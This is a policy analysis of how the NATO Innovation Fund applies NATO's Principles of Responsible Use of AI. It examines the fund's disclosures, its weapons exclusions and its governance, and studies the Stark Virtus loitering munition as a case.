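# The NATO Innovation Fund and NATO's Principles of Responsible Use of AI

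## NATO's six principles and the fund that adopted them

The NATO Innovation Fund is a venture capital fund of more than €1 billion, financed by twenty-five NATO governments. It buys stakes in start-ups working on artificial intelligence, autonomous systems, quantum technology, space and other fields with both civilian and military uses. The *NIF Responsible Investment Strategy* (2026) promises that the fund will invest under the guidance of NATO's Principles of Responsible Use, six short rules for military AI that the alliance adopted in 2021. How far that promise binds anyone is open to dispute, because NATO wrote the principles for governments, in general terms and without a penalty for breaking them, and the fund is neither a government nor a part of NATO.

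### What the principles require

NATO's defence ministers agreed the alliance's first AI strategy on 21 October 2021 (NATO, 2021). The published summary prominently features the strategy's six principles, each one or two sentences long. A small reconnaissance drone can illustrate what they would mean to an engineer. Its software, trained on thousands of labelled images, picks out military vehicles in the camera picture and marks them on an operator's map. The drone is unarmed, but an artillery unit may fire at what it marks.

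Under the first principle, lawfulness, Allies (NATO's member states) are to develop and use AI in line with national and international law, including international humanitarian law (the law of armed conflict) and human rights law, "as applicable". Humanitarian law obliges armed forces to tell military objects from civilian ones, so a unit that acts on the drone's markings has to know how often the software mistakes a farm lorry for an army one, and has to check before it fires. Human rights law matters more when the same drone flies over the home population in peacetime. Liivoja (2025), in *Principles of Responsible Military Artificial Intelligence and Applicable International Law*, compared NATO's list with others from governments and international groups, and found that NATO's is the only multinational list that explicitly mentions human rights law. On Liivoja's reading, obeying the law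 is necessary but not sufficient for responsible use, so the other five principles are still needed.

Under the second principle, responsibility and accountability, people are to develop and use AI with "appropriate levels of judgment and care", and "clear human responsibility shall apply". An army using the drone would have to decide beforehand who answers for a wrong marking that leads to a strike. It might be the operator who passed the marking on, the commander who ordered the strike, or whoever approved the software for service. NATO does not specify which. The wording requires that some person be answerable, but not that a person confirm each marking.

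Under the principle of explainability and traceability, AI should be "appropriately understandable and transparent", with sources and procedures open to review and some form of validation at NATO or national level. The drone maker would record which images the software learned from, which version was flying on a given day and how confident the software was in each marking, so that an investigator could reconstruct a mistake. Explaining why the software took a particular shape for a tank is harder, because this kind of image recognition uses millions of learned numerical weights rather than rules written by a person. Nguyen (2024), in *Responsible AI and data exploitation at NATO*, a set of slides from the alliance's headquarters, listed "still a black box" among the main challenges and noted that it affects the trust of decision-makers, users and the public.

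Reliability is probably the most demanding of the six principles for an engineer. An AI application must have "explicit, well-defined use cases", and its safety, security and robustness are subject to testing within those use cases throughout its life, including under established NATO or national certification procedures. The maker would therefore specify the conditions in which the drone works, for example in daylight, below 500 metres, over open farmland and for six types of vehicle. It would measure missed vehicles and false alarms under those conditions, and measure them again after each software update. Good results on summer footage would not qualify the drone for use over snow. Later in the strategy, NATO links the same principle to protection against interference, manipulation and sabotage, and recommends security audits that stress-test AI. For a vehicle detector, those audits would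 have to include tests with decoys and camouflage.

Governability requires that a system keep to its intended functions, allow "appropriate human-machine interaction", and let people notice unintended consequences and step in, for instance by disengaging or deactivating it when it misbehaves. An operator who sees the drone marking tractors as armoured vehicles must be able to turn off the recognition software or call the aircraft back. If jamming cuts the radio link, nobody can send either command, so the designers have to decide in advance whether the drone carries on, circles or flies home.

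The last principle, bias mitigation, commits Allies to "proactive steps" to minimise unintended bias in data sets and in the development and use of AI. NATO is mainly concerned with bias against people, and mentions gender, ethnicity and personal attributes. The training images for a vehicle detector can also be unbalanced, even though the detector does not classify people. If they include many Western European cars but few of the pickups and minibuses common where the army is fighting, more of the false alarms will affect civilians who drive those pickups and minibuses.

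These duties for the drone maker are one reading of the principles, and another reader could ask for less. NATO put "appropriate", "appropriately" or "as applicable" into four of the six and does not define how much is appropriate. Only reliability and governability come close to something a tester could pass or fail. Other lists of AI principles are similarly loose. Liivoja's comparison shows that five of NATO's principles closely match the five that the US Department of Defense adopted in 2020 (responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable, governable), and that NATO's list adds lawfulness. According to Liivoja, every list in the comparison is guidance with no legal force of its own.

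### Whom they address

In the published summary of the principles, Allies and NATO commit to ensuring that the AI applications "they develop and consider ..." will follow all six. NATO describes the principles as a "baseline" for Allies, acknowledges that some Allies already have national principles, and adds that the NATO principles do not supersede existing obligations. The summary sets no penalty, provides no complaints procedure and gives no body the power to stop a project. It refers to companies and investors as partners. A footnote counts start-ups and venture capital funds as part of the "private sector" with which NATO intends to cooperate, but nothing in the summary places them under the principles.

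The principles do cover machines that act with some independence. In its Autonomy Implementation Plan of October 2022, NATO applied all six to "AI-enabled autonomous systems". It also undertook to align with the guiding principles on lethal autonomous weapons that the parties to a UN convention on conventional weapons had endorsed in 2019. Under those principles, humanitarian law continues to apply fully to all weapons. The fund's reprint of NATO's principles has a slightly wider note that doesn't mention AI, "also applicable to Autonomous Systems". The fund's version would cover a drone that flies a fixed route under ordinary programmed control, but NATO's arguably would not.

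### The 2024 revision and what followed

NATO revised the strategy in July 2024 but kept all six principles unchanged. The technology had advanced, and the revision opens with generative AI, software that produces text, computer code, images and audio on demand. NATO called it "vital" to use such tools, where applicable, "as soon as possible". Nguyen had announced a revision "with a focus on accelerating responsible adoption" in slides from two months earlier.

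The other large addition is testing. NATO now wants an alliance-wide system of testing, evaluation, verification and validation, the checks by which a developer shows that a system does what it should under the conditions in which people will use it. It would draw on test centres affiliated with the Defence Innovation Accelerator for the North Atlantic (DIANA), a NATO body that gives start-ups grants and other help. The centres would need to be able to determine whether an AI application is safe and in line with the principles. Much of this was still an intention in 2024, and NATO conceded in the same document that it needed a better understanding of which skilled testers, safety bodies and certification services existed.

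The need for speed conflicts with the need for testing, and this is clearest in the reliability principle. The principle requires explicit, well-defined use cases, but NATO describes frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems, as "multi-purpose". A vehicle detector's use case can be described on one page, while a language model that both summarises intelligence reports and drafts orders has no such well-defined use case unless somebody restricts what it may do. NATO left the principle unchanged and listed other concerns alongside it: a shrinking supply of good public training data, energy consumption, accountability when people and machines work as a team, and problems that arise when armed forces adopt dual-use products from the civilian market. The last concern is directly relevant to the fund because it invests in dual-use products.

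NATO also mentions the fund by name once in the revision, writing that Allies, DIANA and the fund can "encourage Allied industry" to design and build AI in accordance with the principles. This weakly worded statement is the closest NATO comes, in either version of the strategy, to giving the fund a task.

NATO has since issued several relevant texts, none of which changes the principles. In August 2025 NATO (2025) released the public version of its Data Quality Framework, a common method for measuring qualities of data such as accuracy, completeness and timeliness, and presented it as bringing data management into line with the principles. The Alliance Digital Strategy (NATO, 2026), which followed in January 2026, directs that the use of AI in NATO's digital services "shall be promoted and accelerated, with consideration for" the principles. This wording is weaker than the "in accordance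 with" of 2021, although the strategy also lists adherence to principles of responsible use among the alliance's priorities. Its example indicators of progress include one for operational gains from AI but none for adherence to the principles. In July, heads of state and government announced in *The Ankara Summit Declaration* (NATO, 2026) that they were "adopting powerful AI models". The declaration does not mention the principles, but it is only six paragraphs long, so little can be inferred from the omission.

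US policy has changed more. According to *Europeanising NATO* (2026), a brief from the Estonian think tank ICDS, the United States first led the push for common norms on military AI, then dropped many of the concerns behind NATO's strategy under the second Trump administration in order to compete with China. The 2021 wording is unchanged, but the United States, the alliance's largest military power, now puts speed first.

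### The Review Board and its unpublished standard

On 13 October 2022, NATO's defence ministers agreed to establish a Data and Artificial Intelligence Review Board to turn these general principles into working practice. NATO announced that the board's first task would be to develop a "user-friendly" certification standard for responsible AI, with quality controls and risk mitigation.

According to NATO's (2022) summary of the mandate, each member state nominates one person to the Board, from government, universities, business or civil society. The certification standard was to be a "process standard", which presumably means it would certify how a team builds and checks a system, not how well the finished product performs. The Board would also produce toolkits. Within NATO itself, project leaders would periodically assess their own work against the principles, and staff would have to ensure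 compliance with the standard once it existed. Member states could choose whether to use the Board's tools. NATO also instructed the Board that none of its output may "raise unnecessary barriers" to adopting AI "at the speed of relevance".

The standard would have been the most useful result of the exercise for a start-up. NATO (2023) reported that the Board began work on it on 7 February 2023. According to that report, it would help industry as well as public institutions and turn the principles into "concrete checks and balances", notably on governability, traceability and reliability. The Board was to finish it by the end of that year.

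NATO appears to have published neither the standard nor a toolkit since. Nguyen's slides from May 2024 still describe the Board's task as translating the principles into standards, assessments and toolkits, and list no finished standard among the milestones. Two months later, NATO included standards, assessment templates and review processes among the outcomes it hoped for from the revised strategy. An unclassified conference presentation by NATO (2026) mentions a "Certification Standards Framework", so something may exist inside the organisation, but a company founder cannot look it up. The fund's June 2026 policy describes the Board by its 2022 aims and cites no standard from it. The closest thing to a working public tool is the Data Quality Framework, which covers only data and not, for example, whether a vehicle detector can be switched off.

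### A fund outside NATO

The fund is newer than the principles and separate from NATO, which wrote them. It was formed on 28 July 2023 as a special limited partnership under Luxembourg law, according to its *Article 8 SFDR website sustainability-related disclosures* (2026), which EU rules on sustainable finance require. In this kind of partnership, investors supply the money and a manager, in this case NIF Investment Manager B.V., runs the portfolio. Luxembourg's financial regulator supervises the fund, which has its headquarters in Amsterdam.

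The fund's website describes it, in *The only fund built for the Alliance*, as a standalone firm that NATO established and that operates independently from NATO. Another page, *Connect with us*, says that the fund is not NATO's corporate venture arm and notes that the NATO organisation has no money in it. NATO therefore has no investor's say in what the fund buys. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *To Boost Tech Innovation, NATO Follows Path Blazed by Air Force* contrasts DIANA, a formal NATO body covering all 32 member states, with the fund, which has no formal links to the alliance. The fund does have informal links to NATO. NATO (2026) reported that leaders of the fund took part in a meeting of the North Atlantic Council, NATO's highest decision-making body, on 4 November 2026, and the fund has promised to keep its method for judging responsible use up to date "in collaboration with NATO".

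Each government decides whether to join the fund. It had 24 members until 21 November 2026, when Canada became the 25th and the first from North America, as the Department of National Defence announced in *Canada to Join the NATO Innovation Fund* (2026). Canada had said since 2023 that it intended to join. It has committed €64.59 million, about 100 million Canadian dollars, and a state-owned development bank will hold the stake. This brings total commitments to more than €1.1 billion, according to Dina's *Canada joins the NATO Innovation Fund, its 25th ally, with €64.6m* (2026). Seven Allies remain outside, including France and the United States, which has signed up to the principles but owns no part of the fund that promises to apply them.

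The fund plans for its investments to mature in about 15 years, while commercial venture funds usually plan for seven to ten. A company can change its product and customers several times in that time, so a check at the time of investment covers only a small part of the life cycle to which NATO applies the principles.

### From governments to start-ups

Suppose a start-up with a dozen employees builds the reconnaissance drone. None of the six principles applies directly to the start-up. A NATO country's defence ministry has committed itself to all six, and can write them into the contract if it buys the drone. But that purchase may come years after the engineers chose the training images and designed the control link, and customers outside the alliance have made no such commitment. Other ministries may also give little weight to one ministry's approval. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine,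 Fiona Murray, vice chair of the fund's board, complained in November 2024 that member states lack a common framework, or even a common language, for assessing technology.

NATO wrote its principles for states, so they reach a start-up only if a buyer or an investor passes them on. An investor gets involved earlier than a buyer, while the design can still change, and can make its money conditional on how the company builds the product. The fund has told the governments that own it that it will pass the principles on.

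## What the fund's written policies require

The NATO Innovation Fund's Responsible Investment Strategy, a short policy last revised in June 2026, explains how the fund will pass on NATO's principles. Its commitments vary in strength. The fund invests in companies "guided by" the principles, its investing process is "aligned with" them, and it has developed a method for evaluating technologies "to ensure compliance with" them. A company could satisfy the first two commitments just by being sympathetic to the principles, but compliance would require test results and sometimes a design change, so the evaluation method matters more than the other commitments.

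### The Responsible Use Framework

The fund calls this method its Responsible Use Framework and divides it into five criteria. "Strategic alignment" covers how armed forces might adopt the technology, whether the company can succeed financially and whether the product has both civilian and military uses. "Criticality of capability" covers whether the technology could solve an important defence or security problem for the alliance. "Leadership and governance" covers the founders' attitude and the company's procedures for accountability, safety and legal compliance. The fund uses the "risk assessment" to work out who might be harmed and what would reduce the danger. Finally, it assesses the company, its business strategy and its technology against NATO's principles and international law.

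The fund lists the principles alongside questions about adoption, profit and military need, which any defence investor would ask and which have little to do with responsibility. It publishes no weights, scores or minimum marks, so an urgent military need for a drone might make up for thin test records. An earlier account of the framework left out the commercial questions. In January 2025, *Responsible Investing in Defence, Security and Resilience*, a paper by Murray, Schneider-Sikorsky and Latham that the fund published, described four tasks: checking the technology against the principles, checking the company's accountability and governance, reducing risks through safeguards, and monitoring the company as it grows. The paper also argued that a checklist of environmental, social and governance (ESG) questions "will not suffice" for AI in military decision-making, autonomous systems, biotechnology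 or quantum technology.

After the fund invests, it and the company agree on the main responsible-use topics and draw up an action plan. The fund offers guidance and access to specialists. Every year it reviews how the company and its technology have developed, with the stated aim of ensuring compliance with the applicable principles, and it promises to include these reviews in its annual reporting. The policy sets no deadline for an action plan and no consequence for a company that ignores one.

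The NATO Innovation Fund has some informal leverage. According to its website, it makes initial investments of €3 million to €15 million, reserves money for later rounds, and serves on company boards. A founder who hopes for further investment from the fund has a reason to take the action plan seriously, at least until other investors are willing to provide the money.

### How the fund would assess a drone

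The policy is abstract, but the fund's Head of Sustainability, Brooke Latham, has explained what the method involves. In *Responsible use in DUT and defense investing*, a podcast from the private-markets investment firm StepStone, Latham went through the questions an investor should ask a drone maker. Most concern test, evaluation, verification and validation, and they suit the reconnaissance drone well.

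Latham began with where the training data comes from and how secure it is. Security matters because an adversary who could add altered pictures to the data might teach the software to overlook certain vehicles. The investor then compares the training with the conditions in which the drone will fly. The two will always differ, but the company has to match them as closely as it can. Summer footage alone would not be enough for the vehicle detector.

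The company also needs feedback loops to report faults found in tests and in service to the engineers, and somebody has to check that the engineers fix them. War makes this harder, and Murray and colleagues single out its effect on feedback loops and the availability of data. When a drone crashes behind enemy lines, its recordings are lost to the company, and a unit under fire has little time to report that the software classified a tractor as a tank. The company may therefore learn least about how its software performs in combat, where mistakes do the most harm.

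Latham next asked whether the company keeps a risk register, a list of known dangers and what it is doing about each, and who in the company is responsible for it. The last question was about the operators. A company that sells to border guards may have plenty of time to train them, but in Ukraine the risks are higher and the training has to be adapted to those risks. Latham also wanted design limits that restrict a product to its intended use, since trouble often starts when people use it for something else. For example, soldiers might hang a grenade under a drone that its designers tested only as a camera.

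These questions are more specific than anything NATO has published for companies, and a maker that answered them well would meet much of what the reliability and governability principles require. But they are about how a company works. The fund has announced no acceptable rate of false alarms, and neither the podcast nor the policy mentions the fund testing a product itself. In Latham's example, a start-up with 15 people and a first prototype, the investor is largely judging whether the founders understand the risks. The fund has also not written the drone questions into its policy, so it could drop one without outsiders noticing.

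### Which weapons the fund excludes

The fund will not invest in several kinds of business, including tobacco, gambling, fracking and thermal coal. It also excludes weapons "prohibited by international law", and it names cluster munitions, anti-personnel mines, and biological, chemical and nuclear weapons. It can still invest in other arms, including loitering munitions, which are drones that circle over an area until they find a target and destroy themselves in striking it. The exclusion does not rule out makers of armed drones, but they must pass the Responsible Use Framework.

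Even for banned weapons, the exclusion applies only to companies involved in the "primary activity" of producing or trading them. The French text of the fund's 2026 disclosure is clearer, and covers companies whose main activity ("l'activité principale") is making or selling such weapons. On that reading, a company that earned a tenth of its revenue from cluster munitions would not be excluded, although the fund could still turn it down on other grounds. The fund describes a stricter practice in its *Statement on principal adverse impacts of investment decisions on sustainability factors* (2026), a yearly table of harms linked to its investments, where it rules out any company "involved in the manufacture or selling" of controversial weapons. If the fund follows the stricter rule, it could delete "primary activity" from its policy without changing its practice.

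Recent treaty withdrawals have made it less clear what the phrase "prohibited by international law" covers. The 1997 Ottawa Convention bans the production, use, storage and transfer of anti-personnel mines that the victim sets off. Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania completed their withdrawal in December 2025, and Finland and Poland were due to follow in early 2026. Abramson (2026), in *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty*, calls this the largest number of exits from any humanitarian disarmament treaty. All five countries are part-owners of the fund. Brussels Signal (2025) reported that Lithuania planned to start making mines with Finland in early 2026. Overton (2026), in *Finland's plan to acquire one million landmines*, warns that Finland's order endangers civilians. Lithuania had already left the Convention on Cluster Munitions in March 2025.

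A treaty binds only the states that belong to it. *Legality and Reality* (Delval and Rogers, 2026) points out that China, Russia and the United States never joined the Ottawa Convention. Finland has left it, so a Finnish company that makes mines for the Finnish army no longer breaks it. The company's lawyer could argue that these mines are not "prohibited by international law" in Finland, and that the fund may therefore invest.

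The better reading is that the fund excludes every weapon it names, whatever treaties a particular country has signed. Nuclear weapons are on the same list, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which the fund cites, does not forbid them to the five recognised nuclear powers. One of those is the United Kingdom, another owner of the fund. If the exclusion covered only weapons that are illegal for the state concerned, it would not cover British nuclear weapons, just as it would not cover mines in countries where they are legal. The adverse impacts statement also counts anti-personnel mines as controversial weapons regardless of where a company makes them.

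Some doubt remains because the treaties that the fund says it operates in accordance with include the Convention on Cluster Munitions but not the Ottawa Convention. A cluster bomb made in Lithuania would therefore conflict with both the named exclusion and a treaty the fund has promised to respect, while a mine made there would conflict only with the exclusion. The withdrawals probably do not explain the omission, because the fund had already left the Ottawa Convention out of its disclosure of 2 June 2025, weeks before Latvia gave notice on 27 June, according to Report.az's *Latvia withdraws from convention banning anti-personnel mines*. But the fund could have settled the matter by adding a sentence in June 2026, when all five exits had taken effect, and it left the wording unchanged.

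No treaty bans autonomous weapons. The fund, like NATO, aligns itself with the 2019 guiding principles on lethal autonomous weapons. These principles confirm that humanitarian law applies to such weapons and describe the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons as an appropriate place to discuss them. Neither point prevents the fund from buying a stake in a company that builds weapons able to choose their own targets.

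*Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (ABC News, 2026) reports that governments meeting in Geneva in November 2026 agreed to work on a possible accord by 2028 but made no commitment to binding rules. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) reports that Russia refused to accept the word "negotiate" and that the instrument states are now to "elaborate" has no settled legal status. If these talks produce a binding ban, the fund's exclusion would extend to the newly banned weapons without rewording, because its list of named weapons is open-ended.

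Until then, the fund's position on autonomous weapons depends on how it interprets NATO's call for "clear human responsibility". Latham told StepStone that the debate was shifting from whether a human is in the loop to where in the process a human is responsible for the use of lethal force. Latham preferred the term "human judgment" to "meaningful human control", which the US Department of Defense and many governments avoid. "Human judgment" is the looser term, because a commander who sends a loitering munition to search a particular valley for an hour has exercised judgment even if nobody confirms the target before it strikes.

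### What happens when an investment is in doubt

The fund has published a procedure for doubtful cases in its disclosures, not in the policy. A Head of Sustainability who suspects that the drone maker's test records are insufficient for the Responsible Use Framework, for example, must first consult the Investment Committee, the General Counsel (the fund's chief lawyer) and the Head of Compliance. The matter may end there, for instance if the company agrees to run more tests.

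If the Head of Sustainability concludes, in consultation with the General Counsel and the Head of Compliance, that a breach "cannot be prevented", the Audit & ESG Committee and the Risk Committee are notified promptly. Those committees then consult the Investment Committee on "the appropriate course of action", so that the manager acts "in the best interest of the Fund".

The procedure gives nobody a stated power to stop the investment. The Head of Sustainability can raise concerns and the committees can discuss them, but they are not required to refuse the deal, sell the stake or inform the governments that own the fund. No outside body takes part, including NATO's Data and Artificial Intelligence Review Board. The final decision is also based on the fund's best interest, which may differ from what the principles require. For example, a stake that has tripled in value is good for the fund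 even if the drone's software is unreliable.

The Investment Committee takes part at both stages. When the fund launched, it consisted of the fund's investing partners, with the board of directors overseeing it, according to the start-up news site Sifted. NATO described the directors' role as "supervisory and advisory" when it announced their appointment. In a later Sifted article that BeBeez reposted, Fiona Murray said that the partners make investment decisions independently of the board, and Sifted understood that the partners receive a share of the profits. This is not unusual in venture capital, but it means that the people consulted about a doubtful deal may include those who proposed it and stand to gain from it.

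Breaches of the limited partnership agreement, the contract between the fund and its investors, also trigger this procedure. That agreement may contain stricter terms than the public documents, and if so, the governments could hold the manager to them.

### Three versions of the disclosure

In an Article 8 disclosure, a fund names the environmental or social characteristics it promotes and explains how it will measure them. The NATO Innovation Fund has published three, and comparing them shows that NATO's principles were added late and that the fund does little to measure them.

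| | May 2024 | June 2025 | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Promoted characteristics | Nine, on diversity, suppliers, carbon, climate technology, fossil fuels, and alcohol, gambling and pornography | Climate security; "responsible use of business conduct"; transparent and clean supply chains | Climate security; responsible business conduct; transparent and clean supply chains |
| NATO's principles | Absent | Companies "guided by" them | Companies "guided by" them |
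| Exclusion of banned weapons | Absent | Present | Present |
| Minimum share of investments serving the characteristics | 51% | None | None |
| Reporting terms for companies | Planned for term sheets or side letters | None | None |
| AI indicators | None | In the summary only | In the summary only |

The NATO Innovation Fund's 2024 *Sustainability related disclosures required for Article 8 funds* lists nine characteristics. Responsible use of technology is not among them, and the text does not mention NATO's principles. On an older version of its web page, the fund wrote that it was aligning with the principles in areas such as AI, and referred readers to its disclosures for more on "these characteristics". The 2024 text has indicators for parental benefits and carbon offsetting, but none for whether a machine does what its operator intends.

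The 2024 text was firmer in other respects. The fund committed to putting at least 51% of its investments, measured by purchase cost, into companies and funds that served the nine characteristics, starting three years after its first investment. When it drafted the term sheet, which sets a deal's main conditions, it would also seek to add reporting requirements there or in a side letter, a separate agreement with the company. A founder who signed such terms would have been contractually required to give the fund that information.

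The fund had removed both commitments by June 2025, when the principles first appeared in a disclosure. It had planned to write its aims into contracts when those aims had nothing to do with AI, but the text in which it adopted the principles omits that plan. The fund may still negotiate such terms privately, as investors often do, but it no longer says publicly that it will try.

The label for the second characteristic changed as well. In its 2025 policy, the NATO Innovation Fund promoted "resilience and responsible use of strategic technology", which is close to the subject of NATO's principles. By 2026, this had become "responsible business conduct", a much broader phrase that could apply to any company. In between, in its disclosure of 2 June 2025, the fund promoted "responsible use of business conduct", which makes little sense and looks like an unfinished edit from the first phrase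 to the second.

The new label changed little in practice, because the fund had attached no measure of technology to the old one. Both later disclosures list the same 19 indicators. The seven under business conduct cover violations of international business guidelines, checks for such violations, banned weapons, the gender pay gap, women on boards, complaints procedures and whistleblower protection. The summary at the front of each document mentions "artificial intelligence indicators", along with others for the defence and space industries. But the methodology section contains no indicator for AI, and a company could score perfectly on all 19 with an untested drone. The fund may have removed the AI indicators from the list and forgotten to update the summary, or it may collect them without publishing them.

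### What the reference to the EU AI Act adds

Under the policy, the yearly reviews also check compliance with the EU AI Act, the European Union's 2024 law on artificial intelligence. Unlike NATO's principles, the Act carries fines. For systems it classes as high-risk, it requires risk management, suitable training data, record-keeping, human oversight and adequate accuracy. These requirements cover much of what NATO's principles do, in more specific terms.

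The Act does not apply, however, to AI systems that companies sell or customers use exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. The word "exclusively" matters to a dual-use investor, whose companies may sell to both military and civilian customers. If the drone maker sells one version to an army and another to a civilian border agency, only the army's version is exempt. The agency's version would probably count as high-risk if it detected or identified people at the border, but would face few duties if it only counted cattle. A company that builds one well-documented system for both markets may end up applying the Act's standards to its military product, though no law requires it to.

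The fund could have closed this gap by promising to apply the Act's high-risk requirements to military products too, but its wording does not go that far. It refers to compliance with "applicable PRUs, the EU AI act, international law and standards" (PRUs are the Principles of Responsible Use). This most naturally means that companies must obey the Act where it applies to them, which they have to do anyway. The reference to the Act adds a yearly check by an investor, which might catch a careless company before a regulator does, but it adds nothing for the drone that guides artillery, where a false marking can kill someone.

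### How far the wording binds

The fund did not have to publish an Article 8 disclosure. Its general partner, the company that legally manages the partnership, is exempt from the Luxembourg law on managers of alternative investment funds, so the EU's disclosure rules do not cover it, but it "voluntarily opted" to make the disclosures. Luxembourg's financial regulator might object to a plainly false statement, but judging whether a vehicle detector is reliable enough falls largely outside its role.

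The fund also describes its exclusions as "binding exclusion criteria" that it applies "on a best-efforts basis". A binding exclusion normally rules out an investment, while a best-efforts commitment normally requires the investor only to try to avoid it. In a dispute, the manager could admit that it had invested in an excluded business and still argue that it had met its commitment because it had checked carefully beforehand.

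The best-efforts wording may not weaken the weapons exclusion. It introduces the list that includes gambling, fracking and labour abuses, but the ban on prohibited weapons is in a separate paragraph without it, and the adverse impacts statement calls the weapons exclusion binding, with no qualification. In that separate paragraph, the fund also promises to invest in companies "guided by" NATO's principles. This promise has no best-efforts wording either, but "guided by" is already very loose. The French version is stricter, referring to companies "qui respectent" (that comply with) the principles. The fund has not indicated which language prevails.

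Neither the policy nor the disclosures include a complaints procedure for outsiders who believe a portfolio company has broken the principles. But the governments that own the fund are parties to the partnership agreement and can ask the manager for the yearly reviews. Several of these governments may also buy the same drones, and some want them quickly.

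## What the fund's reports and investments show

The governments that own the NATO Innovation Fund can ask for its yearly reviews of responsible use, but everyone else depends on what it publishes. The most detailed figures so far are in the fund's first adverse impacts statement, which it issued in June 2026 to cover 2025. Eighteen companies returned data. The fund also holds stakes in nine other venture capital funds, but only one, Vsquared Ventures, supplied usable figures on its portfolio companies.

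### What the first adverse impacts statement measures

Most of the statement is about emissions, energy and waste. Six indicators relate to responsible conduct, and the fund has a 2025 figure for only two of them.

| Share of companies | 2025 | 2024 (indicative) |
|---|---|---|
| Making or selling banned weapons | 0% | 0% |
| Violating UN or OECD standards for business | 0% (none identified) | 0% (none identified) |
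| Without a process to monitor compliance with those standards | Not available | About 22% |
| Without a complaints procedure for employees | Not available | About 67% |
| Without a whistleblower policy | Not available | About 44% |
| Without due diligence on human rights and corruption | Not available | About 67% |

The weapons figure comes from the fund's own screening, and no public information contradicts it. It is less certain for companies the fund owns through other funds, because eight of those nine funds did not send full data. The zero for violations is weaker evidence. The fund looked for violations during due diligence but did not measure each company, and it had no 2025 data on which companies monitor their own compliance, so it could easily have missed a violation.

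The 2024 percentages come from a small sample. One company makes up 11% in another row of the same column, so the fund probably had data on nine companies, six of which lacked due diligence on human rights and corruption. A start-up with a dozen employees often has few formal procedures, and the NATO Innovation Fund points out in its disclosure that a company may behave well without a policy or ignore the one it has. But a missing procedure matters more in a company that sells weapons than in one that makes carbon fibre, and the fund does not give separate figures for the two kinds of company.

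The statement has no indicator for AI or for NATO's principles. It gives the average share of women on company boards (10.9%), but not the number of companies that test their software under realistic conditions. The improvements planned for next year concern emissions, pay, board membership and data from the other funds. The fund nevertheless writes in the same document that it invests "in accordance with" the principles, a stronger claim than its policy's wording, "guided by".

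The yearly reviews of responsible use could support that claim. Despite the promise in its policy, the NATO Innovation Fund appears to have published no results from them, not even the number of companies reviewed. The fund also writes a memo for each investment, with a section on sustainability, but these memos are not public either. An outsider who wants to know how the principles work in practice therefore has to start with the companies.

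### How a Virtus strike works

The Berlin company Stark is the most demanding case in the portfolio because its main product, the Virtus, is a loitering munition that uses AI to reach its target. The fund first backed Stark in August 2025. Tech.eu's *Stark raises $62M for weaponised drone systems* put the company's value at $500 million after that round. The fund invested again in June 2026, in a €500 million round that valued Stark at more than €3.5 billion, according to TNW's *Stark Defence raises €500M led by Sequoia and Founders Fund*. By then Germany, a part-owner of the fund, had ordered about €269 million of Stark's drones for its brigade in Lithuania.

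Ukrainian units were already using the Virtus in 2025. Calibre Defence's *Recce-Strike insights from Quantum Systems and Stark*, based on interviews with managers of the two companies and on unpublished video, describes one attack. A squad of a few soldiers drives one or two pickup trucks to a position near the front and launches a Vector, a reconnaissance drone made by Quantum Systems. In this attack, the Vector's camera showed a gun barrel sticking out of a treeline, and the squad recognised a self-propelled howitzer. The soldiers fitted a warhead to a Virtus and launched it.

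Jamming disrupts satellite navigation in the area, so the Virtus used its camera to navigate between waypoints. The Vector, circling higher up, relayed the radio signals. Near the target, the operator clicked on the transmitted picture to guide the Virtus roughly towards the howitzer. The on-board AI then locked on and flew the final approach by itself.

### The Virtus and NATO's principles

No treaty forbids loitering munitions, so whether the Virtus is lawful depends mainly on how an army uses it. Stark promises on its website to work only with NATO members and "their closest allies", and says it embraces the responsible use of AI and autonomy. The first promise limits who can buy the weapon, but neither covers how often the software locks on to the wrong object, which a lawyer would need to know. Stark does not appear to have published an error rate.

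The evidence on responsibility is better. In the Ukrainian attack, identifiable people chose the target, launched the weapon and pointed it at the howitzer. But the squad acted without asking a higher command, which Quantum Systems' manager presented to Calibre Defence as an advantage, and no one outside the squad checked the decision. NATO's wording permits this because it requires clear responsibility, not a chain of approvals. Other armies may have stricter rules.

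It is less clear who is responsible for a software error. The Deutscher Bundestag's *Nationale und internationale Regulierung bei dem Einsatz von KI-Technologie* (2026) records that members of the German parliament asked their government who would be responsible if a fault led an autonomous system to attack civilians. The government replied that it could assess this only case by case. It also described NATO's principles as guiding for all the alliance's partners. A case-by-case answer is normal legal caution, but the second principle seems to call for clear responsibility settled in advance.

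On governability, Forces News' *X marks the spot as Ukrainians keep Russian armour at a distance* reports that once the drone has spotted a likely target, the operator can order it to attack or abort. It is unclear how late the operator can still abort. The AI can take over at a considerable distance from the target, and Stark gives a top speed of 250 km/h for the final approach, at which the last kilometre takes about 14 seconds. If the radio link fails in those seconds, the operator presumably cannot stop the strike. Autonomy on the final approach helps the Virtus against jamming because the drone can attack without a radio link, but this may also remove the last chance to call off a mistaken strike.

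Video provides some traceability. The Vector filmed the attack on the howitzer and the damage afterwards, so an investigator could reconstruct what the squad saw and what the drone hit. Explaining why the software locked on to a particular shape would require records of the software version and its training. Those records are harder to keep when the software changes often, and STARK's *AGENTIC C2 SOFTWARE FOR MULTI-DOMAIN OPERATIONS* advertises that the company "retrains and redeploys mission-critical AI in hours" from battlefield data. That speed would help soldiers whose enemy has changed its camouflage, but it leaves little time after each update to repeat the tests that the reliability principle requires.

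Bias mitigation is the principle with the least public evidence. The German government told parliament that it influences the training of AI through its contracts, and that training data for the systems its forces test or use stays on servers in Germany or the EU, but it did not describe what the data contains. dpa's *Successful test of German drone weapon “Virtus”* (2025) lists the intended targets as main battle tanks, air-defence missile positions and radar sites. Few people would confuse these with civilian vehicles, which may reduce the risk of misidentification. But the Virtus can also carry a fragmentation warhead for unprotected targets, and UNITED24 Media reports that the German army has tested loitering munitions against a target the size of a truck. Civilians also drive trucks, so it matters which vehicles the training images include.

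### The failed trials and the later ones

There is much more evidence on reliability, because witnesses saw the Virtus fail. In October 2025 it missed on all four attempts in trials with German and British forces, according to a Financial Times report summarised by DroneXL (2025). In the German trial, one drone veered off course, its battery caught fire and the wreckage fell into woodland, according to The Jerusalem Post, and one observer called the trial "a disaster for Stark". Two more drones missed days later at the British Army's Haraka Storm exercise in Kenya.

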